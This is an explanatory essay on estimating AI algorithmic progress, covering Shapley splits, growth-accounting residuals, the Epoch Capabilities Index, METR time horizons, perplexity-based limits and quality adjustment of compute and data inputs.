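Suppose a model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss, starts at 100. More compute alone would lower it to 50, better algorithms alone would lower it to 60, and both together would lower it to 30. If compute is counted first, it accounts for 50 points of the drop and algorithms for the remaining 20. If algorithms are counted first, they account for 40 points and compute for 30. Averaged over the two orders, compute contributes 40 points and algorithms 30, so compute's share is 57%.

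Ho and colleagues did this for pairs of well-known models, treating model size, amount of text and the efficiency of each as separate factors. In their final figures, they attribute 50% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3 to model size, 26% to the amount of text and 24% to algorithms. Between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, algorithms account for only 7%, because developers increased model size so quickly in those years. Overall, they attribute 60–95% of the gains to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu had attributed a larger share, 25–70%, to algorithms in computer vision.

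Ho and colleagues present the figures for individual pairs as illustrative because they rest on point estimates from an uncertain fit. Even with more data, Shapley's rule would still split by convention the part of the improvement that occurs only when better algorithms and more compute are combined. The values summarise history reasonably well, but a developer deciding where to spend the next dollar needs to know what more compute or better algorithms would add now.

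### Converting a residual into compute

A residual is easier to interpret before anyone converts it into units of compute. In Merali's consulting experiment, the output is time saved. For each month that a model was newer, the logarithm of task time fell by 0.0069, or 0.083 a year. A separate regression shows a fall of 0.0608 for every tenfold increase in training compute. Compute grew about 6.1-fold a year across the models, so its contribution is

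0.0608 × log₁₀(6.1) ≈ 0.048 a year

Subtracting 0.048 from 0.083 leaves 0.035, which Merali attributes to algorithmic progress, broadly defined to include users' learning. Compute therefore accounts for 58% of the gain and algorithms for 42%. His discussion section reports the same shares, but his abstract reports 56% and 44%.

The experiment randomised which model each worker used, but not how developers had built the models. Newer models generally had more compute, and the compute regression leaves out release date, so the slope probably includes some of the benefit of better algorithms. The slope is also very imprecise. Its p-value of about 0.31 implies a standard error about as large as the slope, so the data are compatible with compute having contributed none of the improvement or all of it.

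The regression in an appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows what happens when one divides such a residual by the slope on compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b × year

Capability here is the paper's index from 38 benchmarks, an earlier scaling of the ECI on which GPT-5 is about half a unit above GPT-4.5. The coefficient b is the yearly rise in capability at constant compute. If a developer only wants to match last year's capability, the passing year supplies b units, so k × ln(compute) can fall by b. The logarithm of compute then falls by b/k, and therefore

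yearly efficiency gain = e^(b/k)

The estimate of b is 0.37 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.46), which implies a gain of about 20-fold a year (interval 7 to 40). The appendix does not report k, but it should be about 0.37/ln(20), or 0.12.

With a slope that small, doubling compute adds only about 0.08 units of capability, so even a modest yearly improvement from algorithms is equivalent to a large increase in compute. Small errors in k also have large effects, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. With b fixed at 0.37, a k of 0.10 gives a gain of 40 times a year, 0.15 gives 12, and 0.20 gives 6.

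In practice, b would not stay fixed. If compute contributes less to a given rise in capability, the time trend has to account for more of it. Suppose capability rises by g units a year while compute grows by a factor of G. Then b = g − k × ln(G), and the formula becomes

yearly efficiency gain = e^(g/k) / G

The whole yearly rise in capability is now divided by k, not just the part due to algorithms. The same paper's main analysis makes it possible to check this formula. It estimates k within families of models that one developer trained at several sizes with the same recipe, so that differences in compute do not coincide with differences in method. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. If compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, the formula comes close to the published estimates:

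| Models used to estimate k | k | Gain from the formula | Published gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 3.5× | 4× |
| Llama | 0.18 | 4.7× | 5× |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 5.9× | 6× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 22× | 20× |

All the models in the table come from Meta, and any of the three families would be a reasonable choice. Using Llama 3.1's slope instead of Llama 2's changes the answer about sixfold, whereas a twofold error in compute growth would change it only twofold.

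Merali does not convert his residual, but the same formula would give a factor of about 3.8 a year, close to several published estimates. The agreement means little because the result depends so heavily on his slope on compute. Half the slope would give a factor of nearly 90, and twice the slope would give a factor below 1, meaning that algorithms had got worse.

### What the newer estimates count

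The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is the sixfold gain in the table, and the intervals for individual families range from 1 to 50. The estimate covers models at the capability frontier and excludes known distilled models. Other choices with the same index give quite different estimates. Estimating k from all the models together, ignoring their dates, raises it to 0.22, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. The yearly gain then falls to between 2.7-fold and 3.5-fold.

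Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure performance by METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Their formula has the same structure:

growth of efficiency = (growth of time horizon / elasticity) − growth of compute

All growth rates here are in natural logarithms per year. The elasticity, the percentage rise in time horizon from 1% more effective compute, is estimated at about 0.454. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow at 1.19, and dividing by the elasticity gives effective compute growth of 2.6. Subtracting 1.4 for fourfold annual growth in compute leaves about 1.2 for algorithmic efficiency. The published estimate, which uses the paper's own data, is 1.265, meaning that algorithmic efficiency multiplies by about 3.5 each year, with a 95%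 interval of roughly 2 to 37.

This estimate uses a unit that people can understand, and it includes gains from post-training. But the elasticity comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred the time horizons for Qwen from other benchmarks. They advise caution about applying the elasticity to other models.

Anson Ho based Epoch AI's figure of 10 times a year on his judgement after reviewing this literature, not on a new regression. The table below shows how much the definitions differ.

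| Estimate | Measure of performance | What counts as a gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | Fewer operations, with the same text | 1.6× |
| Whitfill's speedrun figure, in METR | GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | Fewer operations and faster execution on the same chips | 2.6× |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on three text collections, 2012–2023 | Better pretraining methods and text | 3× (1.5–64) |
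| Whitfill and colleagues | METR's time horizon | Better methods and text, including some post-training | 3.5× (2–37) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model families | Index from 38 benchmarks | Better methods and text, including some post-training | 6× (1–50) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, regression | The same index | The same, with k and the time trend estimated together | 20× (7–40) |
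| MIRI | Scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 2023–2025 | Savings in matching an existing capability, including post-training | 16–60× |
| Epoch AI | Judgement based on several studies | Better methods and text, counting all training compute | 10× (2–50) |

The higher estimates mostly come from broad benchmarks and recent models, so they could reflect faster progress since 2023 as well as a wider definition. Post-training is probably part of the explanation. Epoch AI also estimates that it made early reasoning models about ten times as efficient on some science and mathematics tests. But developers publish little about how much compute they use for it. If an analyst counts only pretraining compute, the compute from a large post-training run raises the model's score but is missing from the inputs, so its effect is included in the residual as if it came from a better algorithm.

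A rate of 10 times a year is also implausible if it comes from new algorithms alone. Efficiency would have risen nearly a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two architectures are, which is one reason he credits better training text with so much of the gain.

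## Choosing the measure of capability

Errors in measured output distort a residual more than errors in measured inputs. In the postwar American example, overstating output growth by one percentage point would raise the residual by a full point, while overstating capital's growth by the same amount would lower it by only 0.35 points, because capital's share multiplies the error. For AI, dividing by the slope on compute then magnifies the output error. If leaked test questions add 2 points to a model's ECI score, then at Cunningham and colleagues' slope of 6.5 points, its developer appears to have 36% more algorithmic efficiency than it has.

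### What the common measures record

A researcher calculates prediction loss by giving a model text that was not in its training data and recording the probability the model assigns to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −log(probability), and perplexity is e raised to that average. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.76 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 47%. The measure needs no answer key, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But prediction loss describes the model before reinforcement learning, the later phase in which developers reward high-scoring answers.

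Loss per token also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with −log terms that add up to 100 for each. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per token look better. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this problem.

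The percentage of benchmark questions a model answers correctly is informative only over a limited range. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The last gain was small because scores were nearing their maximum, not because progress had collapsed. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and random guessing already scores 25%. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring only whether a model reaches a threshold, as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet's accuracy, but this doesn't show how far the model exceeds it.

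To calculate a time horizon, METR estimates how long each task in its suite takes a skilled person, fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of that time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks are tidier than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect growth rates, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations predicted.

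| Measure | Unit | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | Log-probability per token or character | How well a pretrained model predicts unseen text | Gains from reinforcement learning and from reasoning before answering |
| Single benchmark | Percentage correct, or pass/fail at a threshold | One kind of skill over a narrow range of difficulty | Differences between models near the floor or the ceiling |
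| ECI | Points, with an arbitrary zero and unit | A general tendency to score well across benchmarks | Skills that no benchmark tests, and specialisation |
| Time horizon | Human working time | The length of software task a model completes half the time | Untidy work, and tasks too long for METR to time people on |

### How the ECI joins old models to new

The ECI combines many benchmarks so that the scale can extend beyond the range of any one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the equation behind it:

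predicted score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Each model has one ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The logistic link function, σ, turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model should score 73% when its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 95% when it is three units above. On a benchmark with a steeper slope, scores rise from low to high over a narrower range of ability.

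The paper's dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. All the abilities, difficulties and slopes are estimated together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Epoch AI leaves out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these models contribute little to linking the benchmarks.

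Overlap lets us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On the older one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, so B is two units above A. On the newer one, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, so C is two units above B. C is therefore four units above A.

The slopes also have to be estimated from models that took both benchmarks. If two such models are one unit apart on the older benchmark, but their scores on the newer one would put them two units apart at a slope of 1, the newer benchmark must have a slope of 2. C is then only one unit above B and three above A. These estimates are more sensitive to small score changes near 100%. At a slope of 1, two models that score 98% and 99% are 0.70 units apart, but if the better one scored 98.5%, they would be 0.29 units apart. Near 50%, half a percentage point corresponds to only 0.02 units.

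The equation does not determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so both must be chosen. The paper gives WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's published version instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable, just as 23°C is not 15% hotter than 20°C.

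Statistical agencies have a similar problem with prices, because few products stay on sale for decades. In a chained price index, they compare each period with the next, using goods available in both, and multiply the ratios together. This links prices in 1950 to those in 2026 without a direct comparison, but an error in any ratio affects every later figure.

A chained price index can be wrong even when the prices are accurate, a problem economists call chain drift. Suppose coffee and tea each cost $1 and households spend equally on both. Coffee then goes on sale at 50 cents, so the index falls from 1 to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Households respond by spending 80% of their budget on coffee. When coffee returns to $1, the new weights give a ratio of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. The chained index is now 0.75 × 1.8 = 1.35, a rise of 35%, although both prices are back to $1.

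The ECI doesn't drift in exactly this way, because Epoch AI fits all the links at once and different benchmarks partly check one another. But its basket of benchmarks also changes in response to the capabilities it measures, because researchers write new benchmarks for skills that current models have begun to show but have not mastered. If models are improving fastest in mathematics and coding, and most new benchmarks test mathematics and coding, recent progress will look faster than it would have with the old basket.

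The choice of benchmarks affects individual models' estimated ability. Several Claude models score higher on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their estimated ability predicts, and lower on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Gemini models show the opposite pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also reports that its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models score well enough on them to show the ability level at which scores rise.

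Comparisons become less certain further along the chain. In the scores that accompany Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the interval is 5 points wide for o3, a model close to GPT-5, 18 for the original GPT-4, and 35 for LLaMA-7B, a small model from February 2023. The intervals widen partly because of distance from the two fixed models and partly because older models tend to have fewer useful scores. An analyst who fits a long trend is therefore relying on points with very different precision.

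### The same progress on different scales

Whether progress has accelerated depends on the size of the gaps between models, and so on the scale used to measure them. Suppose four models are released a year apart. Their ability on an ECI-like scale rises by one unit a year, and each unit quadruples their time horizon.

| Year | Ability | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 0 | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
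| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 4 hours |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 16 hours |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 64 hours |

Ability rises steadily. Progress appears to be slowing on the benchmark, where the score rises by 23 points, then 15, then 7, but accelerating on the time horizon, which rises by 3 hours, then 12, then 48. The models rank in the same order in all three columns, and each column is a monotone (order-preserving) rescaling of the others.

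The real measures are related in much the same way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that ability predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), and that each additional unit of ability corresponds to a horizon about 40 times longer. So the straight line on Epoch AI's chart and the exponential curve on METR's are largely the same trend on different axes.

A sudden acceleration in a capability index can also depend on how the index is scaled. Suppose an index reads 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6 in successive years, so its pace doubles after it reaches 2. Halving every gap above 2 gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the acceleration disappears. Both versions rank the models in the same order, so the rankings can't show which is right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) spaces models by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve, with only the curve's position and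 steepness varying between benchmarks. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

Compute-equivalent units remove part of this freedom. Suppose the four models in the table perform as well as an old training recipe would with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times the original compute. These multiples are the same whether the last model is given an ability of 3, a score of 95% or a horizon of 64 hours, because changing the scale changes the old recipe's results in the same way. If all four developers used the same compute, algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold each year on every scale.

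The cancellation is complete only if someone runs the old recipe up to the performance in question. Estimates based on the ECI usually extrapolate instead, taking the slope on compute from Llama models, the best of which scores about 128, and applying it to a frontier that reached 150 in 2025. Doubling every ECI score would double both the slope and the frontier's growth, leaving the efficiency estimate unchanged. But stretching only the upper part of the scale would increase the frontier's growth without changing the Llama slope. If this raised frontier growth by half, the sixfold yearly efficiency gain from the previous section would become about thirtyfold.

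Compute-equivalent units also depend on which test defines equal performance, since an innovation can greatly improve coding while barely reducing prediction loss. They do not measure usefulness. Better algorithms can provide more copies of a model, faster copies or more intelligent ones, so Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* examines what a millionfold gain in effective compute would make possible.

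### Better products and new ones

Economists measure quality change with hedonic price indexes, which treat a product as a bundle of characteristics. For computers, one can estimate an equation such as

log(price) = a + b × log(speed) + c × log(memory) + an effect for each year

Comparing machines on sale in the same year shows how much buyers pay for speed and memory. Suppose doubling the speed raises the price by 40%. If this year's $2,000 computer is twice as fast as last year's $2,000 computer and otherwise identical, it counts as 1.4 of last year's computers, and the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 29%. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis adopted this kind of index for computers in 1985, after working on it with IBM. The Bureau had previously assumed that computer prices did not change, so it missed most of the growth in the industry's real output.

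Zhu's series for token prices at constant capability is a hedonic index of this kind. The same regression could provide an output measure for growth accounting. If a one-point rise in the ECI added 5% to the price of otherwise similar models in the same month, each token from a model 10 points better would count as about 1.6 times as much output. This would replace an arbitrary scale with one based on what customers pay. But the best model often has no close competitor, so its price may include a large markup. A developer trying to win customers may also charge them less than its model is worth to them.

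Hedonic adjustment also works only when the new product has more of something that old products already had. For goods with no predecessor, John Hicks proposed imagining the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the product in the year before it appeared. The fall from that price to the actual one measures the consumer's gain. Economists must estimate that imagined price from demand at observed prices, so the result depends heavily on the shape they assume for the demand curve.

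An AI model that can do a task no earlier model could do raises the same problem. If every earlier model scores zero on a benchmark, the scores show that the benchmark is hard but not how hard, so any estimate of its difficulty depends on the assumed logistic curve. The compute-equivalent gain may not exist, because the old method might fail at every scale. The cost of human labour can sometimes substitute for Hicks's starting price. If a person would take 40 hours at $100 an hour, a customer who wants the task done would pay at most $4,000 for a model to do it just as well. The time horizon uses a similar comparison, in hours instead of dollars. Work that no person has managed to do, such as solving an open problem in mathematics, has no human time or wage to compare with.

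### Tests for a change in trend

Epoch AI tested for acceleration in four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, which tests machine-learning programming. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It compared the curves' predictions for the next six months with the actual results, then added another observation and repeated the process.

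On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, described the data best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the test supports a speed-up more firmly than any particular growth rate. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the speed-up to April 2024 on the ECI, where the pace rose by 90%, and to October 2024 on the time horizon, where it rose by 40%.

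WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes any acceleration hard to detect.

Agreement among the other measures is weaker evidence than it looks because they all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The ECI also shares some benchmarks with the mathematics index. The choice of scale affects whether progress appears to accelerate. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon because that puts progress on a roughly straight line. In hours, steady doubling would look like acceleration.

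Existing tests are also becoming too easy for the strongest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly saturated the task suite, so METR had few failures from which to locate the 50% point. Long tasks were also scarce, and METR had often guessed how long they would take a person instead of timing someone, so guesses that were twice the true times would double the estimated horizon.

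Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful. This helps show what models cannot yet do, but a test that every model fails can't measure how fast they are improving.

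### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Prediction loss avoids both problems, since it does not run out of questions and does not require timing people on tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) makes the case for it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that better compression of text, which is equivalent to better prediction, underlies most advances in AI. He proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

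He also published losses for OpenAI's models on a fixed set of internal code that the company keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

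Converting the losses into compute would probably make the acceleration look larger. Under a simple scaling law, the number of compute doublings between two models depends on the ratio of their losses after subtracting the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is 1.9 times as large as the drop from 0.99 to 0.91, but it corresponds to 2.1 times as many doublings if the irreducible loss is zero and 2.9 times as many if it is 0.6. OpenAI's figures aren't enough to determine which value is closer.

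The dates disagree with the ECI's, however. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. GPT-5.2 scores 26 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI. An analyst using loss would find almost no growth in output over the same period in which Epoch AI finds acceleration. Part of the flat stretch could be an artefact of OpenAI's switch to a new tokeniser with GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser produces fewer tokens from the same code, the loss per token would rise even if the model predicted just as well.

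On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the measured loss by changing the training setup or test format. A cap on loss would also encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

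His figures support the first objection well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5. At a slope of 6.5 points, that difference corresponds to about an elevenfold increase in compute. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3, at 0.876 against 0.902, yet scores 137 against o3's 149. Loss and the index rank these two models in opposite orders, so no rescaling can reconcile them.

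Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much of the general trend is not captured by loss. He measured the perplexity of the base versions of 19 open-weight reasoning models, adjusting for tokenisers, and fitted the reasoning models' ECI scores to perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of its pace (95% interval 35% to 75%) came from something other than better prediction. Using web text instead of code hardly changed the result, which makes it less likely that the choice of code alone distorts OpenAI's chart. Ivanov says the figure might not hold for closed models, or under a cap that pushed developers towards other methods.

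He also gives an extreme example of Kaplan's second objection. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens zero probability, but it can be arbitrarily capable at everything else. A developer close to a limit could look for less obvious ways to raise its model's measured loss.

Growth accounting requires different inputs for the two measures. Pretraining loss should be paired with pretraining compute and text, so that the residual measures improvement in pretraining methods. The ECI also reflects reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while answering. For example, Epoch AI's score for Claude Opus 4.5 is for a version that can use up to 32,000 tokens to think. If an analyst counts only pretraining compute, the residual will include the effects of both post-training compute and this extra computation.

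Comparing companies is harder still, because each tests its models on its own code. Kaplan considers the levels of loss incomparable and would compare only the slopes. Even that assumes a given fall in loss is equally difficult on both sets of code, which may not be true if one is more repetitive. He proposes tracking several measures instead, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that he also raised the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, who could check the figures each company now calculates for itself.

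## Counting compute, data and labour in units of equal quality

Measuring algorithmic efficiency requires subtracting input growth from capability growth, so the result depends on how researchers count the inputs. Economists learned in the 1960s how large this effect can be. In *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, Jorgenson and Griliches (1967) argued that if statisticians measured output and inputs accurately, they would find almost no productivity growth left over. They began with conventional figures for the American private economy from 1945 to 1965, in which inputs explained about half of the growth in output, and corrected one error after another until inputs explained nearly all of it.

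### A residual that nearly disappeared

| Correction, added to those above it | Share of output growth explained by inputs | Residual, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| None: number of workers and stock of capital | 52.4% | 1.60 |
| Better index formula | 54.3% | 1.49 |
| Prices of buildings and equipment | 61.0% | 1.41 |
| Hours worked and use of machines | 71.6% | 0.96 |
| Capital weighted by yearly rental, not purchase price | 82.7% | 0.58 |
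| Labour weighted by schooling | 96.7% | 0.10 |

The price correction addressed a flaw in the official figures, which measured the price of new buildings by what builders paid for labour and materials. That index rose 50% between 1947 and 1959, while an index of the price of finished structures rose only 26%. Dividing investment spending by a price index that rises too fast understates the growth of the capital stock, so growth that came from capital is counted in the residual.

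The schooling correction is the easiest to transfer to AI. In 1959, an hour's work by a man with four years of college earned about three times as much as an hour's work by a man with four years of schooling or less. Jorgenson and Griliches took pay as a sign of usefulness and counted the first hour as about three of the second. As the workforce became better educated, labour input per hour rose by roughly 0.7% a year. Labour's share of income in their accounts was about 64%, so the correction removed almost half a percentage point from the residual. In general,

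measured residual = true residual + (input's weight × growth of its unmeasured quality)

A quality-adjusted input avoids the second term because it counts units of equal usefulness rather than raw hours, chips or tokens.

Edward Denison of the Brookings Institution had estimated a residual of 1.37 points a year for 1950–62. In *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis* (1969), he tried to explain why his figure was so much higher than Jorgenson and Griliches's. Part of the difference came from the dates chosen, as Jorgenson and Griliches's own series gave 0.10 points from 1945, 0.74 from 1948 and 0.30 over Denison's period. The largest cause was their adjustment for how intensively machines were used. They took the trend in factories' use of electric motors and applied it to all capital, including houses.

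They gave up most of that adjustment. Griliches (1991), in *Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity*, recalls that the share they could explain then fell from 94% to 43%, though his starting figure differs slightly from the paper's. BEA's *The Evolution of the Measurement of Productivity* (2021) likewise describes their 1972 reply as giving productivity a much larger role. Griliches still thought mismeasured inputs explained a good deal, and says the schooling adjustment was never really controversial. But he warned that a smaller residual doesn't prove an adjustment right. Anyone can shrink a residual by counting more things as inputs, so an adjustment needs independent evidence.

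### From chips to useful operations

Compute looks like the easiest of AI's inputs to count, but an outsider often knows only how many chips a developer used and for how long. To get from there to training compute, the analyst needs two more numbers:

operations performed = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

The peak comes from the chip's specification sheet, and utilisation is the fraction of it that the training run achieves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for pretraining on Nvidia's H800 chips. They assume less for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time generating answers, which keeps the chips less busy. Their main text gives 5–20% and their appendix 1–10%, which shows how little anyone outside a laboratory knows about utilisation in this phase.

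A thousand H800s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days at their 16-bit peak. At 25% utilisation they perform 6.4 × 10²³, and at 5% they perform 1.3 × 10²³. An analyst who counts a developer's compute growth at half its true rate will overestimate the gain in algorithmic efficiency by a factor of two.

Number precision can also distort the count. Denain and Wu put the H800's peak at 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1.51 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit ones. An analyst who estimates operations from chip time and assumes 16-bit training will undercount them by about a third if the developer trained in 8 bits. Multiplying parameters by tokens avoids this problem, but it treats an 8-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one, which is fair only if the lower precision doesn't make the model worse.

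Even a correct count of operations can leave out a lot of engineering work. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a laboratory with 60% utilisation that buys more chips. The larger cluster has new communication problems, so utilisation falls to 40% until engineers write better low-level code and bring it back to 60%. To an outside observer, compute has grown and algorithms seem not to have improved.

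Suppose the laboratory doubled its chips. Without the engineers, it would have had 1.33 times as many useful operations as before; with them, it has twice as many. The engineers contributed a factor of 1.5, but an analyst who counts only operations will attribute the whole doubling to compute. Byrnes prefers this treatment because the alternative can lead to double counting. If the laboratory records both a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and a doubling of compute, the product is 3, although it can do only twice as much as before.

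Byrnes suspects that something similar lies behind Dario Amodei's guess in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. For example, if a new chip supports lower precision and engineers find a way to train with it, the saving is counted once in the chip's higher peak performance and could be counted again as an algorithmic gain. This remains a suspicion, because Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models and Anthropic hasn't published how it adds up such gains. He is on firmer ground in arguing that these savings can't compound for long on a fixed set of hardware, since utilisation can't exceed 100% and a number can't use less than one bit.

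However, if we count the engineers' work under compute, nothing they achieve appears as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, even though their hours still count as research effort in the research stage. As a laboratory assigns more people to keeping ever larger clusters running, its researchers will therefore seem less and less productive.

Leaving out whole phases of training distorts the residual in the opposite direction. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI could only estimate that reinforcement learning used between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the base model. Omitting an amount that small makes little difference. But if a developer raises it from 10% of pretraining compute one year to 100% the next, the growth factor for total training compute is about 1.8 times that for pretraining compute. An analyst who counts only pretraining will then report a true threefold efficiency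 gain as about 5.5-fold.

Compute also goes into making the training text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that distillation and synthetic data, meaning text that models write for other models to learn from, may heavily influence its efficiency estimates for this reason. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters writes 2 trillion tokens for a smaller one. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If the smaller model has 50 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, its training takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The usual count includes only that training, so it omits about a third of the total, even before adding the compute that trained the larger model.

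The same problem affects estimates of how much compute models need to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a figure that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from the prices of open-weight models. After adjusting for better hardware, the compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell about 3.2-fold per year. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of this fall, because small models trained on the outputs of large ones improve as the large ones do. If he is right, much of the apparent efficiency gain in small models came from growth in the compute used to train frontier models.

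### How much algorithmic progress is better data?

Counting tokens treats a page of spam and a page of a textbook as the same amount of data. Epoch AI therefore says "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer, since the gains it describes can come from either better algorithms or better data. Beren Millidge (2025) goes further in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, arguing that forecasters should split AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, and attribute to data most of what they now credit to algorithms.

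Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He can name few changes to the learning methods that had a comparable effect, apart from reinforcement learning and a phase called mid-training, both of which depend heavily on the data.

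He also cites how much laboratories spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and as far as he could tell, most of it came from the large laboratories. Laboratories pay doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers, and they pay for reinforcement learning environments, such as close copies of the Airbnb and Amazon websites where a model can learn to complete tasks.

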